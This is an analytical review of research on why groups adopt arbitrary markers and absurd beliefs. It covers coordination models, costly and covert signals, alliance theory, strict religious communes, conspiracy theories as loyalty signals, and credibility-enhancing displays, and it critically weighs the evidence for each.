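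Suppose there are two equally good customs for dividing an inheritance. When two people deal with each other, each gets 1 + δ if they share a custom and 1 if they don't, where δ (delta) is the gain from agreeing. People can see what a stranger is wearing, but they can't tell in advance which custom he follows. In the model, people also prefer to deal with those who dress as they do, they copy whoever is doing well, and some of them move to a neighbouring group.

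The crucial step is the effect of migration, which McElreath and colleagues illustrate with two groups. Imagine two villages of 100 people. In village A, 90% wear white and 90% follow custom 1, but the two traits are unrelated. In village B, only 10% wear white and only 10% follow custom 1, and again the traits are unrelated. Then the villages merge:

| | Village A | Village B | After merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
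| White, custom 1 | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| White, custom 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Black, custom 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Black, custom 0 | 1 | 81 | 82 |

In village A, 81 of the 90 people in white follow custom 1, and so do 9 of the 10 people in black. Both shares are 90%, so the colour of someone's clothes doesn't help a visitor guess their custom. The same is true in village B, where both shares are 10%. After the villages merge, 82 of the 100 people in white follow custom 1, compared with 18 of the 100 in black. Nobody has changed clothes or customs, but colour now predicts custom fairly well, because most of the people in white came from village A, where most people follow custom 1.

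Copying then strengthens the connection between colour and custom. Let δ be 0.5, and suppose people deal only with those who wear their own colour. Someone in white who follows custom 1 meets a person with the same custom 82% of the time and earns 1.41 on average, compared with 1.09 for someone in white who follows custom 0. If people copy others in proportion to their earnings, and copy colour and custom together, the share of people in white who follow custom 1 rises to about 85% in the next round and 89% in the one after.

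A follower of custom 0 has no reason to deceive others by wearing white, since he would only meet more people whose custom clashes with his. The choice of colour is arbitrary. If village A had worn black and village B white, black would have come to predict custom 1 instead.

In the full model, people sometimes deal with strangers at random or copy their clothes from one person and their customs from another. In one simulation, custom 1 started at 55% in one group and 45% in the other, and the same marker was more common in both, at 80% and 70%. The groups still ended up with different customs and different markers. Markers failed to develop when people sorted themselves too poorly or too often copied clothes and customs separately. The colour is arbitrary, but in no simulation did lasting differences in markers develop without lasting differences in behaviour.

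A professed belief could serve the same purpose as the colour. If a customer says that Saturday is the true Sabbath, a shopkeeper learns when to expect him, and probably also a good deal about how he eats and whom his children may marry. But the model explains only markers that help people coordinate. McElreath and colleagues don't think markers alone can keep people cooperative. They think punishment does that, and that once a group punishes those who break its rules, people have a reason to seek out others who follow the same rules.

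The model predicts that markers should be sharpest at the borders between groups, where strangers with different customs are most common. McElreath and colleagues mention data from the Lake Baringo region of Kenya that seem consistent with this, but consider them inadequate to test the prediction.

### Long hair, Virginia Slims and a stolen election

Wernerfelt is interested in signals that always make somebody think worse of the person sending them, whereas nobody in the two villages thinks worse of a person for wearing white. He puts the claim that the 2020 American election was stolen in the same class as men's long hair in the 1960s and Virginia Slims, a cigarette brand that some women smoked in the 1970s. People used each of these to show support for one side of a social controversy, which won them acceptance from like-minded people and disdain from others.

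In his model, a person sends the signal if α + θβ − γ is greater than zero. Here α is the satisfaction of expressing support for the cause, which is negative for opponents. The value of belonging to the club of supporters is β, and θ is how much this particular person cares about it. The last term, γ, is the cost of other people's disdain. In Wernerfelt's example, half the population are supporters with α = 1 and θ = 2, and half are opponents with α = −1 and θ = 1. Putting in some values for the club and the disdain gives these results:

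| Value of the club (β) | Disdain (γ) | Supporter's gain | Opponent's gain | Who sends the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | Only supporters |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Everyone |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | −6 | Nobody |

Rock musicians had made long hair attractive, and by the 1970s most men wore it, including many conservatives, so it no longer indicated a man's politics.

The form of the signal matters in this calculation only because of the disdain it attracts, so any other visible behaviour that annoyed people as much would work. Publicity links a behaviour to a cause. Philip Morris paid for advertisements to teach people what smoking Virginia Slims meant, and a president with a huge audience spread the claim about the election.

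Wernerfelt says that behaviours such as long hair and election denial have no logical connection to the causes they signal support for, which seems too strong. Long hair broke the kind of social norm that its wearers wanted to relax, and the claim that Donald Trump won is a natural one for his supporters to make. An unrelated claim, such as one about tea, would have needed far more publicity to become a signal of support for him. Wernerfelt also writes that election denial can work as a signal only because it is false. But his model requires only that enough people think it false, which they might do even if it were true. A claim that everyone accepts can't work as a signal, because nobody looks down on the people who make it.

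The model assumes the controversy already exists, so it can't explain why people divided over gender equality. It also doesn't rule out that a group might prefer certain beliefs precisely because they are burdensome to profess.

### Dropping a marker when the wrong people adopt it

If a marker's content is arbitrary, its meaning should change when different people adopt it, even if the marker itself stays the same. Berger and Heath (2008) tested this in *Who Drives Divergence?* with yellow Livestrong wristbands, which a charity sold to raise awareness of cancer.

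Research assistants went door to door at Stanford University and sold the bands to 38 students in one dormitory and 38 in another on the far side of campus. A week later they sold 36 more in a dormitory next door to the first, whose residents took part in extra academic activities and had a reputation as the campus geeks. Other assistants, running a supposedly unrelated survey, asked who was wearing a band before and after the geeks got theirs. The number of wearers fell by 32% in the dormitory next to the geeks and by 6% in the distant one. Both groups had the same time to get bored with the bands, so boredom doesn't explain the difference.

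The students felt close to neutral about the geeks, but rated them as less similar to themselves than the residents of other dormitories. This fits Berger and Heath's preferred explanation, that people drop a marker so that others won't mistake them for a different sort of person. But the evidence is thin. The comparison involved only 36 people and barely reached the usual threshold of statistical significance, and the students may have found the bands less special once more people were wearing them.

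A second experiment, with 76 undergraduates, strengthens the case. They all read several articles, and for some of them one article reported that graduate students ate the most junk food on campus. Later, in what looked like a separate study, the undergraduates chose between pairs of snacks. When other participants could see their choices, those who had read about the graduate students chose less junk food than the others. The article had no detectable effect on private choices, so the difference in public is good evidence of signalling.

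People seem to give up a preference that another group copies only if others read it as a sign of identity. Berger and Heath asked 132 students what share of another group would have to copy a preference before they gave it up. The students said they would drop a hairstyle if 54% of business executives wore it, but would keep their dish soap even if every executive bought the same one. These were guesses about imaginary situations, and the answers did not consistently depend on how similar the students felt to the other group. They would have dropped the hairstyle at about the same percentage whether the group was Princeton students, whom they saw as very similar to themselves, or inner-city teenagers.

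An opinion may be harder to drop than a wristband. Someone who finds that people she doesn't want to resemble share her view of immigration can't stop believing it at will, but she can stop mentioning it or start qualifying it. Those responses would be enough to change which groups visibly hold the view. None of these experiments tested whether people also come to believe such a view less.

### Signals for insiders

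Unlike Wernerfelt's signals, which work because opponents notice them, some signals work because opponents miss them. In *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022) call a signal covert if its intended audience reads it accurately and others mostly miss it. One of their examples is George W. Bush's habit of criticising the Dred Scott decision, an 1857 Supreme Court ruling that upheld slavery. Most listeners heard an opinion that hardly anyone disputes, but many evangelical Christians saw a moral parallel with the ruling that had legalised abortion and took the criticism as a promise.

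To find covert signals, the researchers collected tweets that politically engaged Americans wrote before the 2020 election and showed them to readers from the author's own political group and from another group. They rated a tweet as more covert when the two groups differed more in guessing the author's politics and in how they felt about the tweet. Then 481 participants chose tweets to share with an audience of ten, earning a cent for every like and losing half a cent or a cent for every dislike.

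Covert tweets won fewer likes from the participant's own side and fewer dislikes from the other side. Using rates estimated from the experiment, van der Does and colleagues assumed that 80% of any audience would react to an overt tweet, while 60% of allies and 50% of opponents would react to a covert one. With nine allies, one opponent and a one-cent penalty per dislike, an overt tweet earns 0.8 × (9 − 1) = 6.4 cents on average and a covert tweet earns 0.6 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.9. With one ally and nine opponents, the overt tweet loses 6.4 cents on average and the covert tweet loses 3.9.

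As predicted, participants shared more covert tweets, about 0.73 more per round, when the number of opponents from the other political side rose from one to nine. There was no clear increase when the outsiders were moderates or radicals from their own side. Half of the opponents still reacted to the covert tweets, contrary to the assumption in earlier versions of the theory that none would.

Arbitrary content is especially useful for a covert signal because outsiders can't work out the connection between the words and the group for themselves and need someone to tell them. But a covert signal attracts little disdain, so it can't show commitment in the way Wernerfelt describes. It mainly shows that the speaker has spent enough time among insiders to learn the code.

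### Doctrines as flags

In *The Ideology Is Not The Movement*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to whole doctrines. He asks why Sunni and Shia Muslims are still divided over who should have succeeded Muhammad, when both candidates died some fourteen centuries ago and no caliphate remains to inherit. He answers that the disagreement was a rallying flag for people who already resembled each other.

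Alexander describes four stages. First, people differ in background and temperament but have no name for the difference. As he tells it, many early supporters of Ali had known Muhammad personally, while many supporters of Abu Bakr were later converts from the political establishment. Second, a flag appears, and a vague sense that someone is one of *those* people becomes a question with two possible answers. Third, the groups develop their own heroes, grievances, legal schools and clothes. Fourth, though this stage may never come, the differences fade and the group blends into the people around it. Alexander warns that he knows very little about early Islam and may be relying on biased sources.

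Alexander gives a simpler example, the Robbers Cave experiment, in which researchers divided 22 similar boys at a summer camp into two groups. The groups became hostile almost as soon as they met. After one group, the Eagles, won a game, they concluded that their prayers had helped and that the other group had lost because it swore, so they gave up swearing. Alexander compares this to a religious doctrine, and argues that anyone who blamed the hostility on a disagreement about swearing would have cause and effect backwards.

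If Alexander is right, believers have a reason to defend a doctrine regardless of the evidence for it. An evangelical Christian whose friends, memories and hopes centre on her church may expect the community to disappear within a few generations if its members stop believing. Alexander feels sorry for people in this position because they have to choose between a doubtful belief and a life they love.

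The Slate Star Codex essay offers examples but no systematic test, and its four stages, the last of which is optional, could describe almost any group. Its examples also suggest that a flag's content is often far from arbitrary at first. The succession decided who would rule, so people had good reason to care about it. The content became more arbitrary later, when nothing practical depended on the answer but people still used it to tell the two sides apart. A flag's content can also affect who joins. Alexander describes atheists as sceptical and not very interested in community even before they lose their faith, and a different doctrine would have attracted different people.

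### Bundles of opinions

Most people who follow politics hold a set of opinions, and it's often hard to see why they go together. In *Strange Bedfellows*, Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2023) reject the common view that these opinions come from abstract values such as equality or respect for authority. According to their alliance theory, people choose political allies and then say whatever helps those allies in their various conflicts. Because the allies have little in common, people end up appealing to inconsistent principles.

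The blog post *Are political beliefs the accidental byproduct of political alliances*, on Exploring the Problem Space, reproduces some of the examples given by Pinsof and colleagues. They say that liberals support labour unions but not police unions, and object to the pay of chief executives but not to that of film stars. Conservatives want people to be free to express political opinions at work but don't want athletes to kneel during the national anthem. Pinsof and colleagues see no moral principle behind either group's positions, which are instead alike in whom they help.

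Such opinions are less arbitrary than the colours of the two villages. Someone who wants to help the police can't swap a favourable opinion of police officers for an unfavourable one, the way village A could have swapped white for black. The arbitrary part is which opinions go together. If the police had ended up on the other side of American politics, each side would hold the opposite opinion of police unions and would probably find it just as natural. It would be hard to predict the parties' opinions from their stated principles alone, but someone who knew their allies could do it quite well.

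The American parties have exchanged positions on tariffs. In 1930, Republicans in Congress passed the Smoot–Hawley Act, which raised duties on imports, and most Democrats voted against it. In 1993, the House approved the North American Free Trade Agreement with 132 Republican votes and 102 Democratic votes. Twenty-five years later, a Republican president was raising tariffs again. Alliances explain part of these changes. Many of the manufacturers who supported the Republicans in 1930 wanted protection from foreign competitors, and the labour unions allied with the Democrats in 1993 feared losing jobs to Mexico. But the economy had also changed, so a party with constant principles might still have changed its position on tariffs.

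The psychologist Ruthie Pliskin (2023), in *The Full Equation*, objects that people can hold values and still apply them inconsistently. In survey figures she cites, only 32% of Republicans think a woman should generally be allowed an abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, but 76% would allow one after a rape and 86% if the woman's health were in serious danger. Few people would conclude that Republicans who oppose abortion but allow these exceptions are merely showing loyalty. Pliskin also points out that all the evidence for alliance theory comes from the United States, where two parties have to gather everyone into two camps. She expects values to matter more in countries where small parties can win seats without such compromises. She also notes that shared beliefs sometimes come before an alliance, citing McElreath and colleagues' model, in which people seek out partners who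 follow the same customs.

Brandt and Cassario, in *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, compared the two explanations using a survey from the 2016 presidential election. For each of 16 groups, such as feminists, police officers and Muslims, they measured how strongly Americans' dislike of the group depended on their party. They tried to predict this from how conservative people thought the group was, as a measure of its values, and from how many of its members voted for Trump, as a measure of its alliances. The two measures predicted the pattern about equally well, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.81, and each improved the prediction when added to the other.

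The two measures failed on different groups. Republicans dislike Muslims more than Democrats do, as one would expect from Muslims' mostly Democratic votes. A theory based on values predicts the opposite, because Americans see Muslims as fairly conservative. Votes did worse than perceived values at predicting attitudes to feminists, rich people and labour unions. Brandt and Cassario studied only 16 groups, and they measured whom people dislike, not what they believe. They also note that their data can't show whether people choose allies who share their values or adopt the values of their allies.

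## Why groups profess what outsiders find absurd

To mark a group, a belief only has to be common inside it and rare outside. Plenty of unremarkable beliefs meet that condition, yet many groups profess things that outsiders find ridiculous. This may be only because sensible claims spread to outsiders and then no longer mark the group.

In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, Williams explores the hypothesis that groups often embrace beliefs because outsiders find them absurd. On this account, professing a belief that outsiders ridicule is useful because it shows commitment to the group.

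### Burning bridges

The hypothesis depends on a short chain of reasoning:

1. Members of a group want to know who will stay loyal, because they share money, secrets and risks with one another.
2. They can't take a person's word for it, because an opportunist will promise loyalty too.
3. Someone who professes a belief that outsiders find absurd loses standing with those outsiders.
4. This does little harm to a person who will stay in the group and a lot of harm to one who may want to leave.
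5. **So** professing the belief is good evidence of commitment, and members reward people who do it.

The fourth step keeps opportunists out because they expect to lose more than committed members do by professing the claim. Suppose membership is worth 5, and anyone who professes a certain claim and later leaves the group loses friends and jobs worth 10. A committed member has a 10% chance of leaving, so her expected loss is 1. An opportunist has a 70% chance of leaving, so his expected loss is 7. On average, she gains 4 by professing the claim and he loses 2.

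If the claim were milder and a leaver lost only 4, the opportunist's average loss would fall to 2.8, and he would profess it too. If it were so shocking that a leaver lost 60, even the committed member would face an average loss of 6 and keep quiet. The claim therefore distinguishes the two only if it is absurd enough to deter the opportunist but not so absurd that it also deters the committed member.

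Burning bridges means showing loyalty to one group by doing or saying things that make other groups reject you. The term comes from the commander who destroys the bridge behind his own army so that his soldiers can't retreat. Those soldiers will fight hard even if they weren't brave to begin with. Similarly, an opportunist who professes an absurd claim without thinking ahead has less to gain by leaving the group afterwards, which gives him a reason to be loyal even though he had no loyalty to reveal.

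Brusse, Handfield and Zollman give the example of a gang tattoo in *Explaining costly religious practices*. The tattoo does no harm to a member who stays loyal, but it may get him killed if he tries to join another gang. An opinion is easier to get rid of, because someone who leaves a sect can publicly renounce its teachings, and outsiders may welcome him more warmly for it.

Not every odd opinion alienates other groups. In *Do conspiracy theories efficiently signal coalition membership?*, Mus, Bor and Petersen (2022) say a claim can alienate them by contradicting what nearly everyone accepts or by insulting them. Conspiracy theories often do both, since they usually accuse somebody of secretly harming innocent people. The paper cites research in which people who shared such theories expected others to judge them badly and exclude them. But if a third of the country believes a theory, someone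 who professes it can still turn to those people for support.

### Shibboleths

Simler made a related argument about religion four years before *Crony Beliefs*, in *Religious Beliefs are Shibboleths* (2012), a post on his blog Melting Asphalt. He argued that religious beliefs, such as those about talking animals, virgin births and walking on water, have to be crazy because only crazy beliefs can distinguish members from everyone else. A shibboleth is a word or custom that reveals who is an outsider. In the biblical story behind the term, soldiers made fugitives say "shibboleth" and killed those who couldn't pronounce the first sound.

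Simler compares religion with baseball. He says there is no substantive reason to prefer the A's to the Dodgers, so supporting one of them shows loyalty to a local community. If the Dodgers paid $100 to anyone wearing team clothing, a Dodgers cap would show only that its wearer wanted the money. Similarly, a belief supported by good evidence is a poor sign of loyalty, since people may hold it because of the evidence.

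This comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Simler's. Supporting the A's isn't crazy. Outsiders may have no reason to adopt a belief even though it contradicts nothing they know, as with the belief that Saturday is the true Sabbath. An absurd belief also exposes its holders to ridicule, and Simler would need the argument about burning bridges to show that groups benefit from that ridicule.

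Simler explains how a group can keep an absurd belief going. Most such beliefs concern the past, an unspecified future or the supernatural, so experience seldom contradicts them. Members also treat heresy as cheating, and they punish both heretics and those who fail to punish heretics. Simler concludes that the craziness of a creed indicates how strong the community is.

If members punish doubters severely enough, though, opportunists will profess the creed as well. Outsiders can still infer that the community is powerful, but members learn very little about each other's sincerity.

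Wilkins (2018), in *Costly Signaling and the Function of Denialism*, similarly argues that silly beliefs, religious or not, are honest signals of group membership because they are hard to fake. It isn't obvious that they are hard to fake, since anyone can say that the earth is flat, although it is difficult to keep one's friends and job afterwards.

### Sacrifice and stigma

Economists came to the subject by studying strict religious groups, which attract members despite prohibitions that seem to benefit nobody. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, treats such a group as a club whose members together produce the benefits they enjoy. Hymns sound better when everyone sings, and help in hard times is more reliable when everyone gives it. A free-rider can enjoy both without contributing much. The group can't easily measure enthusiasm, but it can see whether a member wears the required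 clothes or has given up alcohol.

Demanding rules reduce free-riding in two ways. They deter people who want the group's benefits while contributing little, and they make life outside the group less rewarding, so members put more time and effort into it. Iannaccone uses a model to show that perfectly rational members may be better off with stigma, self-sacrifice and bizarre restrictions than without them. Only the deterrent effect involves signalling. A ban on dancing, for example, could raise church attendance even if every member were equally committed and had no need to signal it.

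Iannaccone and three colleagues later tested the idea in a laboratory experiment that Oxford University Press (2013) described on its blog. Players could choose which group to enter, and could keep their money or give it to the group. The experimenters multiplied whatever they gave. In the "high sacrifice" groups, a dollar that a player kept was worth only 55 cents to him.

People might want this rule, even though it wastes part of the money that members keep, because it makes giving almost free. Suppose that each dollar given to the group returns 50 cents to every member, including the giver. If a kept dollar is worth a full dollar, giving it away costs the player 50 cents. In a high-sacrifice group, where a kept dollar is worth only 55 cents, giving it away costs him 5 cents, and the other members gain as much as before. Free-riders tended to avoid the high-sacrifice groups, and the people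 who joined them contributed more. The players didn't have to profess any creed, so the experiment supports Iannaccone's account of sacrifice but doesn't show that an absurd belief can have the same effect.

### How long communes lasted

Communes are a good place to test these ideas outside the laboratory because they collapse if members don't do their share of the work. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected historical data on the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed. The requirements ranged from giving up certain foods to abstaining from sex and cutting ties with the outside world (Patheos, *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail*, 2009).

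The religious communes lasted much longer than the secular ones. Communes with more requirements also lasted longer, but only among the religious ones. Sosis and Bressler conclude that their results support some aspects of the signalling theory of religion.

Other studies also found that religious communes outlasted secular ones. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, cite a 1973 study of 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious ones, 63% survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. In a study of 17 Californian communes, the religious ones lasted 20 years on average and the secular ones 10.

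Signalling explains these results less well than it first seems to. If strict rules worked by keeping out uncommitted people, they should have helped secular communes too, since having to give up meat would put off opportunists in either kind of commune. Long-lived communes also had more time to make rules, so survival may have led to strictness rather than the reverse.

Other explanations of the religious communes' success don't involve signals. Bader and colleagues describe one by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and may leave if they don't get it, whereas members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a few bad years needn't discourage them. Doctrine may also settle who is in charge, which spares a religious commune some of the quarrels that break up secular ones.

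Bader and colleagues analysed 454 modern American communes, using directories from 1995 and 2000 and tracing many of the groups missing from the later one. After allowing for other differences, they found that religion had no significant direct effect on whether a commune survived those five years. The factors that mattered were its population, its age and whether it owned its land. They also recorded joining fees and income sharing as measures of economic sacrifice, but they don't emphasise either as an influence on survival.

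This seriously challenges the older findings, most of which came from simple comparisons between religious and secular groups, but it doesn't refute them. The directories left out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are among the strictest religious communities in the country. And if religion helps communes survive, comparing communes of the same age will hide part of its effect.

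Most rules in these studies concern food, sex, property and contact with outsiders. Celibacy is a much greater sacrifice than accepting an odd doctrine, so the communes are at best indirect evidence for Williams's hypothesis about beliefs.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Williams expects beliefs that signal loyalty to be most common among people with the most to gain from showing it. In his Hear This Idea interview, he infers that members with low status should be especially prone to them. He suggests that men may be too, citing some evidence that men care more about group membership while women prefer one-to-one relationships. He also expects such beliefs to be specific to one group, and perhaps massively at odds with the evidence, because that provokes stigma.

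His last prediction is that such beliefs will have little connection with the rest of what a person thinks and does. One of his examples is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory from the 2016 American election that linked senior Democrats to a human trafficking operation in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Tens of thousands of people endorsed the story, but most only left the restaurant one-star reviews online, and hardly any seem to have called the police or gone to look.

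The prediction about low-status members could help rule out a rival explanation, that people hold strange beliefs because they get all their news from one side. If news alone were responsible, an insecure newcomer and a respected veteran who followed the same news should hold the same beliefs, but Williams expects the newcomer's to be more extreme.

*New study explains when some conspiracy beliefs can lead to action*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, summarises three studies of more than 6,000 Americans. Conspiracy beliefs on their own were only modestly associated with behaviour, roughly as Williams would expect. But a belief better predicted people's attitudes to actions such as vaccination when they were more certain of it or considered it more important. This result fits poorly with Williams's account, because a belief that shows loyalty should be very important to the person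 who holds it and still have little effect on what he does.

The prediction is also hard to reconcile with beliefs that endanger the people who hold them. Funkhouser's *Dangerous Beliefs, Effective Signals* (2023) describes a Covid sceptic who refuses the vaccine. Most pretenders would avoid that risk, so taking it gives his friends better evidence of sincerity than his words do. But he takes it only because the belief guides his behaviour. If beliefs that signal loyalty are as isolated from behaviour as Williams expects, they are physically safe to hold, and the only penalty for holding them is other people's disapproval.

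### Do conspiracy theories mark a side better?

Mus and colleagues ran what they believe is the first direct test of whether conspiracy theories are especially good markers of a coalition, a set of people who take the same side in a conflict. They reasoned that if endorsing a conspiracy theory alienates people outside the coalition, listeners should be quicker to sort speakers into sides when the speakers endorse one.

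Participants looked at photographs of eight young men, four black and four white. Each man appeared for 20 seconds with a statement about the environment. Two of the black men and two of the white men wanted more environmental protection, and the other four wanted less. The participants then spent a minute listing countries to take their minds off the statements. Finally, they took a surprise memory test in which they had to say which man had made each statement.

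The researchers studied the mistakes because someone who mentally sorts the speakers by their views will more often confuse two environmentalists with each other than an environmentalist with a sceptic. A person guessing at random would make more wrong-side errors than same-side errors, because each speaker has four men on the other side and only three others on his own. To correct for this, Mus and colleagues multiplied the number of wrong-side errors by 0.75.

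Every statement contained a position and a reason for it, and the researchers wrote a plain and a conspiratorial version of each reason. They predicted that the conspiratorial versions would make participants sort the men more by their views and less by race, which was irrelevant to the argument. In the first experiment, with 1,147 Americans, the reasons were either all plain or all conspiratorial. Participants might have seen conspiracy theorists on both sides as a single group, so in the second experiment, with 1,195 people, only one side gave conspiratorial reasons. A pilot study brought the total to 2,462 participants.

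The table gives the strength of the sorting, where zero means none:

| Reasons the speakers gave | Sorting by environmental views | Sorting by race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: all plain | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| First experiment: all conspiratorial | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Second experiment: all plain | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Second experiment: one side conspiratorial | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Of the four predicted changes, only the drop in sorting by race in the first experiment was statistically significant, and it didn't recur in the second. Participants clearly noticed who was on which side, but conspiracy theories didn't reliably make them notice it more.

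Mus and colleagues say their conspiratorial statements may have been too mild. In a preliminary test, readers rated these statements 5.35 on average for how conspiratorial they were, compared with 4.36 for the plain statements. The researchers wanted the two versions to be as alike as possible, and they suggest trying more extreme claims such as Pizzagate.

The experiments measured how easily people recognise which side a speaker is on, while Williams's hypothesis is about how committed they think he is to that side. A football fan's scarf and his tattoo identify his team equally well, but the tattoo is better evidence that he will still support it in ten years. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that absurd beliefs are better markers of identity, but weaker evidence against the idea that they are better proof of loyalty.

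### Which falsehoods earn trust

Galak and Critcher (2022), in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, come closer to measuring loyalty. In five studies, conservative and liberal Americans judged politicians whose statements a fact-checker had labelled false. Galak and Critcher distinguished general trustworthiness from what they call partisan trustworthiness, the belief that a politician's own side can trust him and the other side can't.

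Galak and Critcher found that a politician's falsehoods could damage his general trustworthiness among both parties. But falsehoods that advanced his party's policies also signalled partisan trustworthiness. Among both Republicans and Democrats, people who shared his politics and saw him as trustworthy in this sense were more willing to excuse the falsehood, and even thought better of his morals outside politics. The effect remained after Galak and Critcher allowed for people dismissing the fact-check as fake news or assuming that the politician had made an honest mistake.

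The results support the idea that a false statement can show loyalty, but they only partly fit the theory of burning bridges. None of the falsehoods had to be absurd. People were less forgiving of falsehoods about a politician's own past, which is easy to explain because an invented story about a knife fight does nothing for the party. They were also less forgiving of falsehoods meant to stop legally eligible people from voting. A theory based only on alienating the other side would predict that these earn more trust, since they should outrage opponents at least as much as a false claim about the minimum wage. People seem to care whether a falsehood serves goals that the party openly supports.

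### Who pays for professing a conspiracy theory

The best-supported step in Williams's reasoning is that people with absurd beliefs lose standing with outsiders. Gundersen, Biddlestone and Kunst (2025), in *The Dual Impact of Believing and Spreading Conspiracy Theories*, asked 418 Americans to judge eight fictional people who believed conspiracy theories, spread them, did both or did neither. Participants saw believers and spreaders as less competent, moral and warm, thought them more likely to take part in conspiracies themselves, and were less willing to have contact with them.

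The audience was especially critical of characters who spread theories they didn't believe. Sincerity mattered to this audience, although Wernerfelt argued that it makes no difference whether people who deny an election result mean what they say. Unlike audiences in ordinary life, this one was told what the characters secretly thought.

Participants who held conspiracy beliefs themselves were less critical, and on some measures their judgments were reversed. This roughly fits the hypothesis that a claim that offends outsiders must bring some benefit among insiders. But the pattern didn't appear in a second study with 412 participants, in which people chose between blurred faces to build up a picture of how they imagined a believer or spreader, and others rated the pictures. The imagined believers and spreaders were again rated poorly, whatever the participants' own views. Gundersen and colleagues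 also didn't measure whether people trust those who share their beliefs to stay loyal, which is different from liking them.

*Endorsing easily disproved lies acts as a psychological "power move" for some* (Stein and Rutchick, 2025) reports a survey of 5,535 people in eight countries during the pandemic. Seeing prevention measures as a contest of symbolic strength was the strongest predictor of believing misinformation about Covid, stronger than political beliefs or thinking style. People with this attitude agreed, for example, that "Following coronavirus prevention guidelines means you have backed down". Most participants didn't share the attitude.

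Stein and Rutchick suggest that for people with this attitude, the easier a claim is to disprove, the more defiance it shows. This is close to Williams's idea, but the intended audience is different, since a person who wants to show the enemy that he won't give in may not care whether his own side trusts him. The survey can't establish that people preferred a claim because it was easy to disprove. Someone who already thinks the pandemic is a hoax will naturally feel that wearing a mask means backing down, so the misinformation may have produced the attitude.

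None of these studies varied only how absurd a claim was and then asked members of the speaker's own group how likely he was to desert them. Doing so would test Williams's hypothesis more directly.

### Other uses for a falsehood

*The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby, 2020) proposes three ways in which a false claim might help a group in a conflict. It might show members' commitment, but it might also mobilise them against an enemy or get them all to pay attention to the same thing at once. Petersen and colleagues present these as hypotheses, without firm evidence.

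Petersen and colleagues begin with animals that bluff. Male deer judge each other's size by their roars before deciding whether to fight, and many species raise their hair to look bigger. An opponent who falls for the bluff gives up a fight he might have won, so natural selection favours animals that see through it. They argue that this pressure to detect deception is weaker inside a human group. If a false rumour helps members act together against a rival, the person who spreads it and the people who hear it all benefit, and none of them gains much by correcting it.

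Pizzagate is a poor test of the three explanations, because a story about enemies who traffic in human beings could serve all three purposes. Belief in a flat earth seems a better test, because it is hard to see whom it would mobilise against whom. The explanations also differ on how believable a falsehood should be. A rumour meant to make people fight has to convince them, so it should be as plausible as possible, whereas a claim meant to burn bridges with other groups should strike outsiders as ridiculous.

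Williams doesn't think every unfounded belief is a signal. In *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), he distinguishes beliefs that show loyalty from beliefs that people benefit from spreading, such as flattering ideas about their own group and hostile ones about its rivals. Many absurd political claims could fit both categories.

### Displays that make a belief credible

In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a different explanation of why sacrifice and strange beliefs go together. People who learn from others can be misled by someone who says one thing and believes another. Henrich proposes that learners protect themselves by watching for actions that would leave a speaker worse off if he didn't mean what he said. A villager who says that the well is clean and then drinks from it is more convincing than one who only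 says so. Researchers now call such actions credibility-enhancing displays. In religion they include fasting, vows of poverty and martyrdom.

Simler thinks a group benefits from the craziness of its beliefs, whereas Henrich thinks craziness is an obstacle that believers' sacrifices help to overcome. Henrich cites experiments in which young children believed more firmly in germs than in God or the Tooth Fairy, although they couldn't see any of them. The children didn't believe in mermaids, which adults mention without ever acting as if mermaids were real.

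A little strangeness makes a story more memorable. In one comparison of Grimm's fairy tales, the well-known ones contained two or three things that violate our basic assumptions about the world. But people can remember a story without believing it. Henrich points out that millions of people know Mickey Mouse but none would die for him.

Henrich's theory may explain why strict rules seemed to help only religious communes. When members see others give up sex or property for God, they become surer that God exists, which makes their own sacrifices easier to bear. A secular commune's rules might not start the same cycle, because its members expect results they can check for themselves.

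Brusse and his colleagues use the church collection to show how the two theories differ. If giving is a signal, people who see a woman put money in the plate learn that she is committed to the community, and they treat her better in future. If it is a credibility-enhancing display, they learn that she really believes God rewards generosity, and become more likely to believe it and give money themselves. The signal could work even if nobody in the church believed in God. Brusse and his colleagues conclude that the theories are complementary and that existing data fit both reasonably well.

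When a member puts up with outsiders' ridicule for her creed, others may trust her more, as Williams's hypothesis implies, and may also become more confident that the creed is true, as Henrich's theory implies. Researchers could measure both effects in the same people, but most have studied only one. *Exposure to Credibility-Enhancing Displays Predicts Adoption of Conspiracy Beliefs* (Grimes, 2023), for example, applied Henrich's theory to conspiracy theories. Brusse and his colleagues mention one field study that tested both explanations. Henrich and the anthropologist Manvir Singh examined how people in a traditional Indonesian community judged religious leaders who observed restrictions on their own behaviour, and the results supported both explanations.

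## Beliefs that display status, ability or virtue

A group member who professes an absurd belief may convince the others that she will stay, but they learn little from it about whether she is clever, kind or well informed. People also want to know these things, because they have to decide whom to follow, hire and marry. Williams therefore holds that people shape their beliefs to signal their traits as well as their loyalties.

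Opinions that signal a trait usually differ from opinions that signal loyalty. An opinion that 80% of members share can help show who belongs to the group, but not which members are the cleverest. Suppose that one member in ten is an expert, and that half of the experts but only 2% of the other members hold some difficult opinion. A member who holds it then has about a 74% chance of being an expert. If the opinion becomes fashionable and 40% of the other members adopt it, that chance falls to 12%, barely above the 10% chance for a member picked at random. But the opinion becomes a better marker of membership. We would therefore expect people who want to stand out to abandon an opinion as those who want to fit in adopt it.

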